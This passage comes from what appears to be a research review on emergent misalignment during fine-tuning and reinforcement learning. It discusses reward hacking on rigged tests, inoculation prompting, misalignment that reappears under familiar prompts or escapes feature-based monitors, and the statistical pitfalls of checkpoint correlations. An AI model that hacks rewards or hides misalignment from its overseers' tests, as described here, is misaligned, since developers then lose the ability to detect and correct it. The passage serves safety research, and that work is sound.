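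Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours close in meaning to the training task deteriorate first. Giving someone insecure code without mentioning the flaws is a kind of deception, so it is closer to untruthfulness than to a wish for power. If they are right, a developer could treat untruthfulness as a warning that a wish for power may follow. But of the 15 runs that showed either problem, only five showed both, so this warning would produce many false alarms and miss some cases.

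### Loss can fall after skill has levelled off

Zhang and colleagues measured learning by the loss on the training data, and found a much closer connection with misalignment. In most of their comparisons, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the falling loss:

misalignment ≈ a − b · ln(loss)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and dataset, so each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment.

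Both results can hold if the loss keeps falling after the skill score levels off. In a simplified example, a model chooses between a secure and an insecure version of a program, and picks the insecure one with probability p. Its skill score is p, and its loss is −ln p.

| Skill (p) | Loss | Misalignment added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2.35b |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 2.31b |

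Skill rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9, while misalignment's two increases are nearly equal. The skill score measures only what the model usually does, whereas the loss also depends on how confident the model is. Training continues to affect that confidence after the behaviour has stopped changing.

In real training, the loss never gets close to zero because there are many ways to write the same insecure program. Much of its later fall may come from the model learning the style of the examples, and it isn't obvious why that would make a model more malicious. Researchers could check how much of the fall comes from style by calculating the loss separately for the lines that contain the security flaw. A simpler test would be to plot the alignment gap in Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs against training loss, which they recorded, instead of against skill.

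To look for exceptions to this rule, Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model with different schedules for the size of the weight changes. Some schedules reduced the changes smoothly, some restarted them at intervals, and others cycled them up and down. The researchers then compared pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned. The largest difference in harmlessness within such a pair was 15.7 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful topics, but 2.1 points on all 320 questions, so most of the apparent exception was noise. Runs with a lower loss tended to give more harmful answers, with a correlation between loss and harmlessness of 0.45 on the 24 questions and 0.75 on all 320.

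However, the schedules may have been too similar to produce a different solution. The cyclic schedules had almost the same loss curves when they shared a learning rate, and the smooth ones eventually converged too. The experiment makes it unlikely that a developer could avoid misalignment just by changing the schedule, but another training method might still reach the same loss without causing misalignment.

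### Low loss without misalignment

One such way is to stop the model from strengthening the internal features associated with misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on bad financial advice, after which 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. With a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that OpenAI used to find its persona features, they identified 20 features that could both cause and repair the misalignment. They then trained a fresh copy of the model with an added penalty:

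total loss = training loss + λ · (growth of the 20 features in the harmful direction)²

With λ set to 1,000, the share of misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21%, while the model gave about as much bad financial advice as before. A much stronger penalty cut the share to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the penalised layer, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% without that side effect, and the model learned the financial task as well as before. A model can therefore reach a low training loss without becoming misaligned. The connection that Zhang and colleagues found applies to ordinary fine-tuning, and a forecast based on it would give false alarms for models trained with such a penalty.

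When training continued for more epochs, or passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored the original activations at the penalised layer, which suggests that it now depended on other features in or before that layer. A monitor that read only the 20 penalised features would probably have missed the misalignment's return.

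Internal measures can also level off too early to track misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and found that a model's movement along their seven traits built up over roughly 60 steps. When they trained all the weights instead, the movement reached its full size within 10 steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had advanced. Their monitor, calibrated on LoRA runs, then missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

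### Signs of a gradual rise from the start

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) presented then unpublished training curves from the team that ran the original insecure-code study. He reported that insecure code and misaligned answers both became more common gradually during training, with no clear delay between them. The gap between the insecure-code model and the secure-code model was visible very early, and earlier still in models without instruction training. Evans cautioned that the team did not know how robust this was.

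The team's more sensitive measurement could explain part of the difference from Schreiber and Goldstein. Besides the rate of misaligned answers, the team tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to them. If that probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, misaligned answers become ten times as likely, but a sample of 720 completions would still contain fewer than one on average, so a misalignment score based on samples would stay flat. The logarithm doesn't explain the whole difference, because the team also saw the ordinary probabilities rise gradually.

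Evans tentatively suggests that each training step that makes insecure code more probable also makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and that nothing in the data counteracts this because every example shows bad behaviour. If so, misalignment should keep growing as long as extra malice lowers the loss, even if the model already writes insecure code nearly every time. This explanation resembles OpenAI's persona account and also fits the results on loss.

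If misalignment grows gradually, the delay that Schreiber and Goldstein found is mostly the time misalignment takes to become large enough to detect. That would be better news for developers, because a more sensitive test could find it while there was still time to act. The test would have to measure misalignment itself, because the skill score would still level off too soon.

### Bad medical advice and wrong mathematics

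Misalignment came much sooner when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly misaligned. None had a safe checkpoint after step 4, and one had no safe checkpoint at all. On average, only 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss had happened by the last safe checkpoint.

Schreiber and Goldstein contrast this with the 93% for insecure code, but that figure measures skill, not loss. Loss can still have far to fall when skill is nearly complete, so the two percentages exaggerate the difference. Step numbers are a fairer comparison, and misalignment still arrived earlier than with insecure code, at about step 4 or before instead of between steps 8 and 40. Some of the sentence completions concern human safety and welfare, which reckless medical advice affects directly, so the supposedly unrelated test partly tested the trained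 behaviour.

In a workshop study also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked training on medical data in finer detail. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on clean, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of medical and mathematical answers, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. A judge scored every checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination (invented facts) and for malice (an active wish to harm or manipulate).

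On the bad medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and peaked at about 95. Malice followed 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps) later, according to Park and colleagues. They propose using hallucination as an early warning that leaves time to stop the run or filter the data. Their explanation is that a model easily returns to the many false claims in its original training text, whereas malice requires undoing more of its safety training.

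The 18-checkpoint delay between hallucination and malice doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The paper dates the onset of malice to steps 14 to 16, only seven or eight checkpoints after training began, so hallucination can't have preceded it by 18. Counting from step 2, the lead is six or seven checkpoints, and the ranges given for the two peaks differ by five to ten. The longer delay may compare other points on the curves. In any case, there was little time to react, because by step 20 the malice score had reached 31 on the mildly bad data and 47 on the strongly bad data.

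On mathematics, hallucination rose above 60 but malice stayed near zero. Park and colleagues nevertheless list an onset of malice at steps 160 to 186, which must reflect a very low threshold. A developer who treated hallucination as a sign of coming malice would have been right about the medical runs but wrong about the mathematical ones. A plausible explanation is that wrong medical advice endangers the user while wrong mathematics does not, in which case the in-domain signal needs to measure harm as well as falsehood. One small model and two subjects are not enough to establish this.

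Schreiber and Goldstein found the reverse order on medical data. Alignment scores fell within a few steps, while only seven of the 12 models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, usually much later. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which a model can still reject while inventing other facts. A careless sentence about someone's safety can also lower an alignment score without showing the malice that Park and colleagues looked for.

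### What early stopping achieves

If misalignment comes after the skill, a developer can stop training once the model has learned the skill but before it becomes misaligned. In five of the seven misaligned code runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have kept a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, the best safe checkpoints had 75% and 87%. But the researchers found these checkpoints by running the alignment test on every checkpoint and comparing the results with those of a secure-code model. Stopping early this way makes the test on unrelated tasks more necessary, because the skill score doesn't show when to stop.

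OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers slowed its training by setting the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and its alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. This is further evidence that two models can be almost equally good at a bad task but differ greatly in misalignment. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because such slow training probably left the loss higher.

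An early-stopped model may also be less safe than its score suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two such models with hostile system prompts, including one that told the model to be evil. Under that prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one, so stopping early had apparently prevented most of the misalignment. In Qwen3-235B, the misalignment had already formed by the early-stopped checkpoint, even though that checkpoint passed the ordinary test. Under three hostile prompts, 43 to 48% of its answers were misaligned, much closer to the fully trained model's 52 to 53% than to the secure-code model's 21 to 27%.

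Prompts that aren't hostile can also bring out such hidden misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. That rose to 25% when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data. These were finished models rather than early checkpoints, but a developer choosing when to stop training could also miss misalignment by testing only with prompts that look nothing like the training data.

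## Why models that cheat equally often differ in broader misalignment

Two models can perform a bad task equally well and still differ in misalignment because one has trained for longer, or because developers told them different things about the bad behaviour, either in the training prompt or in earlier training. Jose and Stastny provide the clearest evidence of this for reward hacking. Their models learned to cheat at almost every opportunity, so their hack rates were similar, but some became much more misaligned than others.

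### The same hacks, presented in three ways

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A program that does what the problem asks fails these tests, so the model has to cheat to earn the reward. It can end the program before the tests run, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Each run lasted 24 steps, about one pass through the problems.

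In the first setting, the system prompt described both hacks without approving of them. In the second, the prompt also told the model that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. One version said the only goal was to pass the grading script. The other asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help developers understand their environments.

In the third setting, the researchers introduced the approval before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents portrayed hacking as a useful way to find flaws in AI training. One was a magazine article, dated 2035, about how the industry had learned to value systems that exploit loopholes.

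Misalignment rose as the models began to hack, with or without the documents, but did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. The models that had read the documents learned to hack faster, and nearly all of them were hacking after 10 to 15 steps, but by the last checkpoint the hack rate was about 100% in both settings.

Each run's final misalignment score is an average of ten test results. The five runs whose prompt only described the hacks scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs that followed the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. A permutation test on the run averages suggests that this difference is not due to chance. Models trained with an inoculation prompt and no documents scored about as low as models that never hacked. This benefit may depend on the model or the environment, since Golechha and colleagues found none in theirs.

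Part of the gap existed before the models learned to hack. The documents alone raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in one scenario, the one about a new monitoring system, from about 0% to about 90%. That scenario makes up a tenth of the score. Without it, the average scores were:

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
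| Documents approving of hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

At the same hack rate, misalignment had risen four times as much in the models given the documents as in those without them. When the researchers closed the loopholes, the same training raised the document model's misalignment only to 0.334, so about a quarter of its rise would probably have happened without any hacking. The remaining rise of 0.098 is still about three times the rise in the models without documents.

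Jose and Stastny argue that the difference in misalignment does not come from extra practice at hacking, although the document models started hacking earlier. The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces only attempts that beat their group's average, so the model stops learning once every attempt is a successful hack. Each run therefore gets roughly the same amount of training in hacking, whenever the hacking starts. Consistent with this, misalignment in the document models stayed flat once the hack rate reached its ceiling.

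### Why approving of hacking did not prevent misalignment

The documents did change what the model said about hacking. It approved of hacking when asked directly, and it still approved more often than the original model after another model had argued against hacking for four turns. It also judged its own hacks more favourably. On average, it was more positive about hacking than the original model given the milder inoculation prompt. A developer relying on these answers would have expected the documents to work at least as well as the prompt.

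Jose and Stastny suggest that a model learns from its original training text to associate reward hacking with misalignment, so when reinforcement learning teaches it to hack, it becomes misaligned in other ways too. An inoculation prompt gives the model an innocent reason for the hack while it is hacking. The documents gave the model a favourable opinion of hacking, but at this scale they apparently didn't remove the older association, and the researchers think they may even have strengthened it. The model's opinion of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

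One experiment tested part of this explanation with an association the model did not already have. It used about 19,000 new documents stating that AI systems which hack their rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect on how often the original model gave moral reasons based on consequences. After the model was trained on the documents, learning to hack raised that rate considerably, though the documents alone did not. So invented documents can create an association that changes the effect of later training, even if they fail to remove an existing one.

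This explanation is tentative because the researchers inferred the association between hacking and misalignment from the outcome rather than measuring it. They could measure it by comparing how strongly examples of hacking activate something like OpenAI's toxic persona before and after training on the documents. They also tested only one model in one environment, and a much larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

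Documents worked better in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes, and did not try to change the model's view of bad behaviour in general. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about this mode, then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with a prompt that said the mode was on. When the prompt left out the word, average misalignment on six unrelated tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents. The rate of dangerous advice was 21%, compared with 49%.

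This fits Jose and Stastny's distinction, since an invented word has no earlier associations to overcome. But documents in which the special mode made the model talk about baking also reduced misalignment somewhat after fine-tuning, so part of the benefit may come from giving the bad examples any distinctive label. The method was also sensitive to its settings and did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights.

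If the association matters, presenting hacking as worse should increase misalignment. According to Jose's 2026 post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Anthropic reported this effect in reinforcement learning, but he could not reproduce it in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers who forbade GPT-OSS to hack partway through training also saw almost no effect on its other behaviour.

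### How an inoculation prompt changes what training teaches

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction afterwards. Wichers and colleagues suggest instructing a model that might learn to cheat on tests to hard-code the solution. In a simpler demonstration, Tan and colleagues used training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With the right instruction, a model can learn one habit without the other.

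One proposed reason is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. In an invented example of supervised fine-tuning, a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.5 with it:

| | Probability of the cheating answer (p) | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| With the instruction | 0.5 | 0.69 |

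The instruction removes most of the loss before the weights change, so training puts less pressure on the model to become more inclined to cheat in general. This agrees with Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions work better as inoculation if they draw out more of the behaviour before training. However, safety-trained models often refuse openly harmful instructions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to make the untrained model give bad advice, and the researchers had to try ten rewordings of one prompt to find a stronger version.

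Inoculation also makes a checkpoint's hack rate depend on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models on their arithmetic game with an added sentence that hinted at the loophole. Both models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the sentence and almost never without it. A developer who logged only the hack rate during training would have judged both models thoroughly dishonest, while one who measured it only without the hint would have judged them honest. Measuring both would show how much the hint changes the behaviour.

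### Misalignment that returns with a familiar prompt

Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment conditional if it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They found conditional misalignment in models after three common remedies: diluting the bad data, adding safety training afterwards, and inoculation.

Diluting the insecure code in the training data left much of the misalignment in place. When asked for answers as Python strings, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on data that was 20% insecure code, and 25% of the time after training on 90%. A topic can also trigger misaligned answers, as the Python format did. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when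 it was asked the same question about a fishing trip.

Safety training left less misalignment behind. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions under the Python prompt, which is low but about ten times the rate without the prompt. Anthropic's reward-hacking study is more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues report that its safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model could take actions.

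To test inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the format of the 90 examples. The researchers then trained new copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did so when the instruction was present. In some copies, the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back.

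These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers that mostly came from other models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, usually with written reasoning, and both of these may reduce broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers from a model that reasoned first cut the rate from 18.4% to 6.3%, and including the reasoning in the training data cut it to 3.1%.

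Reinforcement learning does not eliminate the problem, though. O'Brien and colleagues used it to reward models for giving dangerous advice in the special mode. Afterwards, prompts that replaced the invented word with an English synonym, or said that the mode was off, often still produced misaligned answers. The strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

A developer can't test every possible prompt, but may be able to find the risky ones. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on five sets of bad advice, with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. On average, the 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

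Kwon and colleagues next tried a range of other prompts and compared the activations each one produced with the average activation over the training examples. Prompts whose activations were closer to that average drew more misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7-billion-weight model. Similarity in wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, gave a correlation of 0.67. Developers already have the training prompts, so they could compare activations at any checkpoint to decide which prompts to test. The correlation does not show that similar activations cause the misalignment, and the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning of two Qwen models.

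The low scores of Jose and Stastny's inoculated models also don't rule out conditional misalignment. Most of the test scenarios have nothing to do with programming and do not resemble the training prompt. Inoculation prevented misalignment in those scenarios, but the models might still be misaligned in a coding task whose instructions sound like the inoculation prompt.

### Keeping the narrow behaviour and blocking the broad one

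Some defences are meant to let a model learn a narrow behaviour without becoming more broadly misaligned. They are useful to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because these companies may not know what is in a customer's data and don't want to prevent legitimate training. If such a defence works, misbehaviour on the training task no longer predicts misalignment on other tasks.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. These are the results of training on bad medical advice:

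| Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The model gave equally bad medical advice with no defence and with the selected examples, but its misalignment on unrelated questions differed by a factor of 13. The results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but this difference is large, and the pattern was similar for legal and security advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalised fine-tuning separated bad financial advice from broader misalignment in much the same way.

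The steering method works somewhat like an inoculation prompt. It adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift that way, and removes it afterwards. It gave the lowest misalignment on unrelated questions but also reduced the narrow behaviour. In a small reinforcement learning test on mathematics, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with strong steering lowered it to 38%.

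To select the harmless examples, Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score from becoming very large when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. Training on examples with a high score makes a misaligned character costly, because that character would predict them badly. The misaligned models used for scoring had not trained on the dataset in question, so a provider wouldn't need to know in advance what a customer's bad data looked like. The researchers also dropped refusals from the selection, because these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

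However, adding harmless examples dilutes the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that dilution may hide misalignment so that it appears only when prompts resemble that data. The 1.5% in the table therefore doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone.

Newer methods are meant to make inoculation more reliable. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights that already produce the unwanted behaviour and are removed after training. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a post about the method, claims that it suppresses misalignment more strongly than prompting does and also works for behaviour that is hard to elicit with a prompt.

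Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that varying the wording of the inoculation prompt can make the model less dependent on one phrase. This helped wanted behaviour carry over to ordinary prompts, but it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. It pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated prompts or opposite instructions, so that the model learns not to treat similar-sounding instructions as a trigger.

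### Prediction within one training recipe

Hacking may still predict misalignment when a developer keeps the model, its earlier training, the prompts, the data mixture and any penalties fixed. Jose and Stastny's curves support this, since misalignment rose when hacking began in both settings without inoculation. A developer who had seen several such runs could reasonably treat the start of hacking in the next one as a warning.

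The warning would still be a poor guide to how misaligned the model will become. Across all ten tests, the model's misalignment score was about 0.24 before training. Runs with identical settings all learned to hack in nearly every attempt, but their final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

Runs with the same settings also differed in misalignment in O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. With an inoculation prompt, at least one run became misaligned outside its training prompt, while others did not. With the most varied set of documents, misalignment stayed close to zero in every run. A training recipe can therefore affect how much misalignment varies between runs as well as its average level.

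When developers change the training setup, a rule fitted to earlier runs can overestimate or underestimate misalignment. Suppose a developer finds that, in runs with a plain description of the hacks, a hack rate near 100% goes with a misalignment score of about 0.3. This rule would predict too much misalignment after the developer adds an inoculation prompt, and too little after the developer adds documents that approve of hacking. The developer can't tell which error to expect from the purpose of the change, since the documents were supposed to make the model safer.

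The developer would need to rerun the tests on unrelated tasks under the new recipe, at several checkpoints and in more than one training run, alongside a no-hack control run. Some of the test prompts should resemble the training prompts, to catch misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. Testing the model just before reinforcement learning would also help. At that point, the document model was already misbehaving in about 90% of attempts at the monitoring scenario, even though its answers about hacking suggested that the documents had worked.

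## What a correlation across checkpoints can and cannot show

Even under a fixed training recipe, a signal can correlate strongly with misalignment across checkpoints when the two are unconnected. Both usually rise during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. To rely on the signal in the next run, a developer needs evidence beyond what a shared upward trend would produce.

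### Why rising measures correlate

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against this by chance were many millions to one, yet Yule considered the correlation meaningless. The test assumes that observations are independent, but each year's death rate is usually close to the previous year's.

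Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but it is usually close to 1 or −1 over a short stretch, because each wave is nearly a straight line there. A training run that ends while both measures are still rising is like one of these short stretches.

An invented run with five evenly spaced checkpoints has the same problem:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
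|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Misaligned answers | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 8% |

The two rows correlate at 0.97, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at −0.30. The signal rises by 10, 20, 20 and 10 percentage points, while misalignment rises by 1, 2, 1 and 3. Misalignment rose most when the signal was already slowing down, and the 0.97 correlation doesn't show this. A rank correlation is even more misleading here, since it is exactly 1 whenever both measures rise at every checkpoint.

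Two unrelated series can correlate strongly even without a steady trend, for example when both are random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 values each, and the usual test gave a significant result for about three-quarters of the pairs. When five unrelated walks were used to explain a sixth, the result was significant 96% of the time, and the five walks appeared to account for 59% of the variation in the sixth on average. A developer who tries many signals on a single run could easily find a combination that fits just as well by chance.

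Saving more checkpoints doesn't do much to prevent large correlations between unrelated measurements that drift during training. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, simulated pairs of independent random walks with 10,000 values each, and the middle 95% of the correlations still ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that rank correlations, such as the commonly used Spearman's coefficient, have the same problem. As the walks get longer, the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient approaches about 0.47 rather than zero. Shuffling the values of one walk to see what chance would produce doesn't solve the problem either, because the shuffled series no longer drifts as the original did.

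The R² of 0.77 between Φ and misaligned answers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, slightly outside the range that Ernst and colleagues found for random walks. But their random walks have no tendency to rise, while training pushes both of these measures upwards, so the comparison is too lenient.

### Why a lead does not settle it

Beigi and colleagues base their case on the earlier rise in Φ. This counts against a single cause affecting both measures at the same time, but a common cause could also affect them with different delays. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model better at explaining programs within 50 steps and erodes its safety training over 100. The model would then get better at explaining hacks before misaligned answers became common, even if neither change affected the other.

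A developer could still use such a signal as a warning if every run followed the same course, but then the step number would work just as well, and the developer wouldn't need to measure misbehaviour.

A lead can also come entirely from the choice of thresholds. In another invented run, the hack rate rises by 0.5 percentage points per step, and the share of misaligned answers is always a fifth of the hack rate. If the threshold is 5% for both, the hack rate crosses it at step 10 and misalignment at step 50, a lead of 40 steps even though the two rise together without delay. If each threshold were half of that measure's final level, the lead would disappear.

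Researchers also tend to notice rare behaviour late. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, the probability that a test of 100 answers contains none is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, a developer has to test about 300 answers to bring the chance of seeing no misaligned ones down to 5%. Hacks are easier to catch early because training itself produces a steady supply of attempts to check. Suppose that misaligned answers start at the same time as hacking, that their rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every ten steps, and that the developer tests 100 answers every ten steps. There is then a 55% chance that the developer will have seen no misaligned answer by step 30.

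Random variation can also make onset look too early, because onset is the first checkpoint where the measured rate reaches the threshold, and every checkpoint is another chance to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the true rate of misaligned answers stays at 3%. A test of 100 answers then has an 18% chance of reaching the threshold, and the chance that at least one of ten checkpoints does so is 87%. Requiring two crossings in a row, as Beigi and colleagues do for hacking, makes false onsets much less likely but delays the detection of real ones.

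### A run counts as one observation

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Twenty checkpoints from one run are therefore not twenty independent tests of whether hacking is correlated with misalignment. Granger and Newbold make the same point about economic data: when a series changes smoothly, a new value adds little information because it is close to the previous one.

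Testing a single run more thoroughly has a similar limit. If researchers score n transcripts from each of R runs, the standard error of the average misalignment score is

√( s_run² / R + s_transcript² / (R · n) )

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_transcript is the standard deviation between transcripts from the same run. Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.4. A thousand transcripts from one run give a standard error of 0.042, and 100,000 from the same run only reduce it to 0.040. A thousand transcripts spread over five runs give 0.022. An analysis that treated all thousand transcripts as independent would claim 0.013 in either case.

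Jose and Stastny present their results in both ways. The error bars in their main chart treat evaluation samples as the unit, which they acknowledge can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix they reduce each run to a single score and compare the scores with an exact permutation test. If the documents approving of hacking made no difference, any four of the nine scores could equally well have belonged to the four document runs. The number of ways to choose four out of nine is

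9! / (4! · 5!) = 126

All four document runs scored higher than the other five, so the actual division gives the largest difference of all 126 possible divisions. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest this test can produce with nine runs. Without the monitoring scenario it is 0.016, because two of the 126 divisions then give a difference at least as large as the actual one.

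With fewer runs, the test cannot detect even a large effect. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1 for three runs against three, and 0.33 for two against two. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model on insecure code at most twice. No single model's result could be significant by this standard, however many completions they scored, so their argument has to rest on the pattern across models.

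The permutation test compares two kinds of training, so it does not show whether a signal follows misalignment within a run. To test that, researchers could borrow a method from neuroscience, which faces much the same problem in relating brain activity to behaviour over time. Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, tests whether a series from one experiment predicts another series from the same experiment better than it predicts one from a different experiment. If a signal follows misalignment within training runs, the signal from run 1 should match misalignment in run 1 better than misalignment in runs 2, 3 and 4. If both measures merely rise on the same schedule in every run, they will match equally well however the runs are paired. Five runs can be paired in 120 ways, so a permutation test could again give a p-value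 as low as 0.008. With four runs the minimum is 0.04.

One run might simply learn faster than another, which would bring forward both the signal and misalignment. Harris has a version that adjusts for a third measure, which could be the training reward. For each run i, it calculates

G(i) = average over runs j of [ r(Xᵢ, Yᵢⱼ) − r(Xⱼ, Yᵢⱼ) ]

Here X is the signal and r is the correlation. Yᵢⱼ is the part of run i's misalignment that cannot be predicted linearly from the third measure in runs i and j. An average G clearly above zero means that the signal contains information about its own run that the third measure does not. The adjustment has to use both runs, because Harris got a significant negative result after adjusting for the third measure in run i alone, in a simulation where that measure explained the whole connection.

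### Removing the trend

The simplest remedy is to analyse changes as well as levels. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, analysing changes cut false findings for pairs of random walks from 76% to 8%. They also cite a study of British consumer spending in which two economic measures explained 99% of the variation in levels but essentially none of the variation in changes.

Granger and Newbold warn that this is not a universal solution, and several features of checkpoint data make it less reliable, including measurement error. If each misalignment figure in the invented table came from 300 answers, the standard error of a change would be about 1.6 percentage points, while the changes are between 1 and 3 points. Noise of that size could hide a real connection, and with only four changes, a correlation of −0.30 is no evidence that the two measures are unconnected.

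Changes at the same step can also fail to correlate if misalignment follows the signal after a delay. Researchers could compare the signal's changes with later changes in misalignment, but the more delays they try, the more likely one is to fit by chance. Analysing changes also removes only steady drift. Hacking often spreads in a short burst, and if an unrelated effect of training peaked in the same part of the run, the changes would still correlate.

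Adjusting for the training step directly tests whether the signal predicts misalignment better than the step number alone. In the invented table, removing a straight-line trend from both rows leaves a correlation of −0.30, the same as the correlation between the changes in the two rows. A straight line describes most training curves poorly, so with several runs it is better to compare checkpoints from different runs at the same step. If the runs with the highest signal at step 100 are also the most misaligned at step 140, the step number can't explain the correlation.

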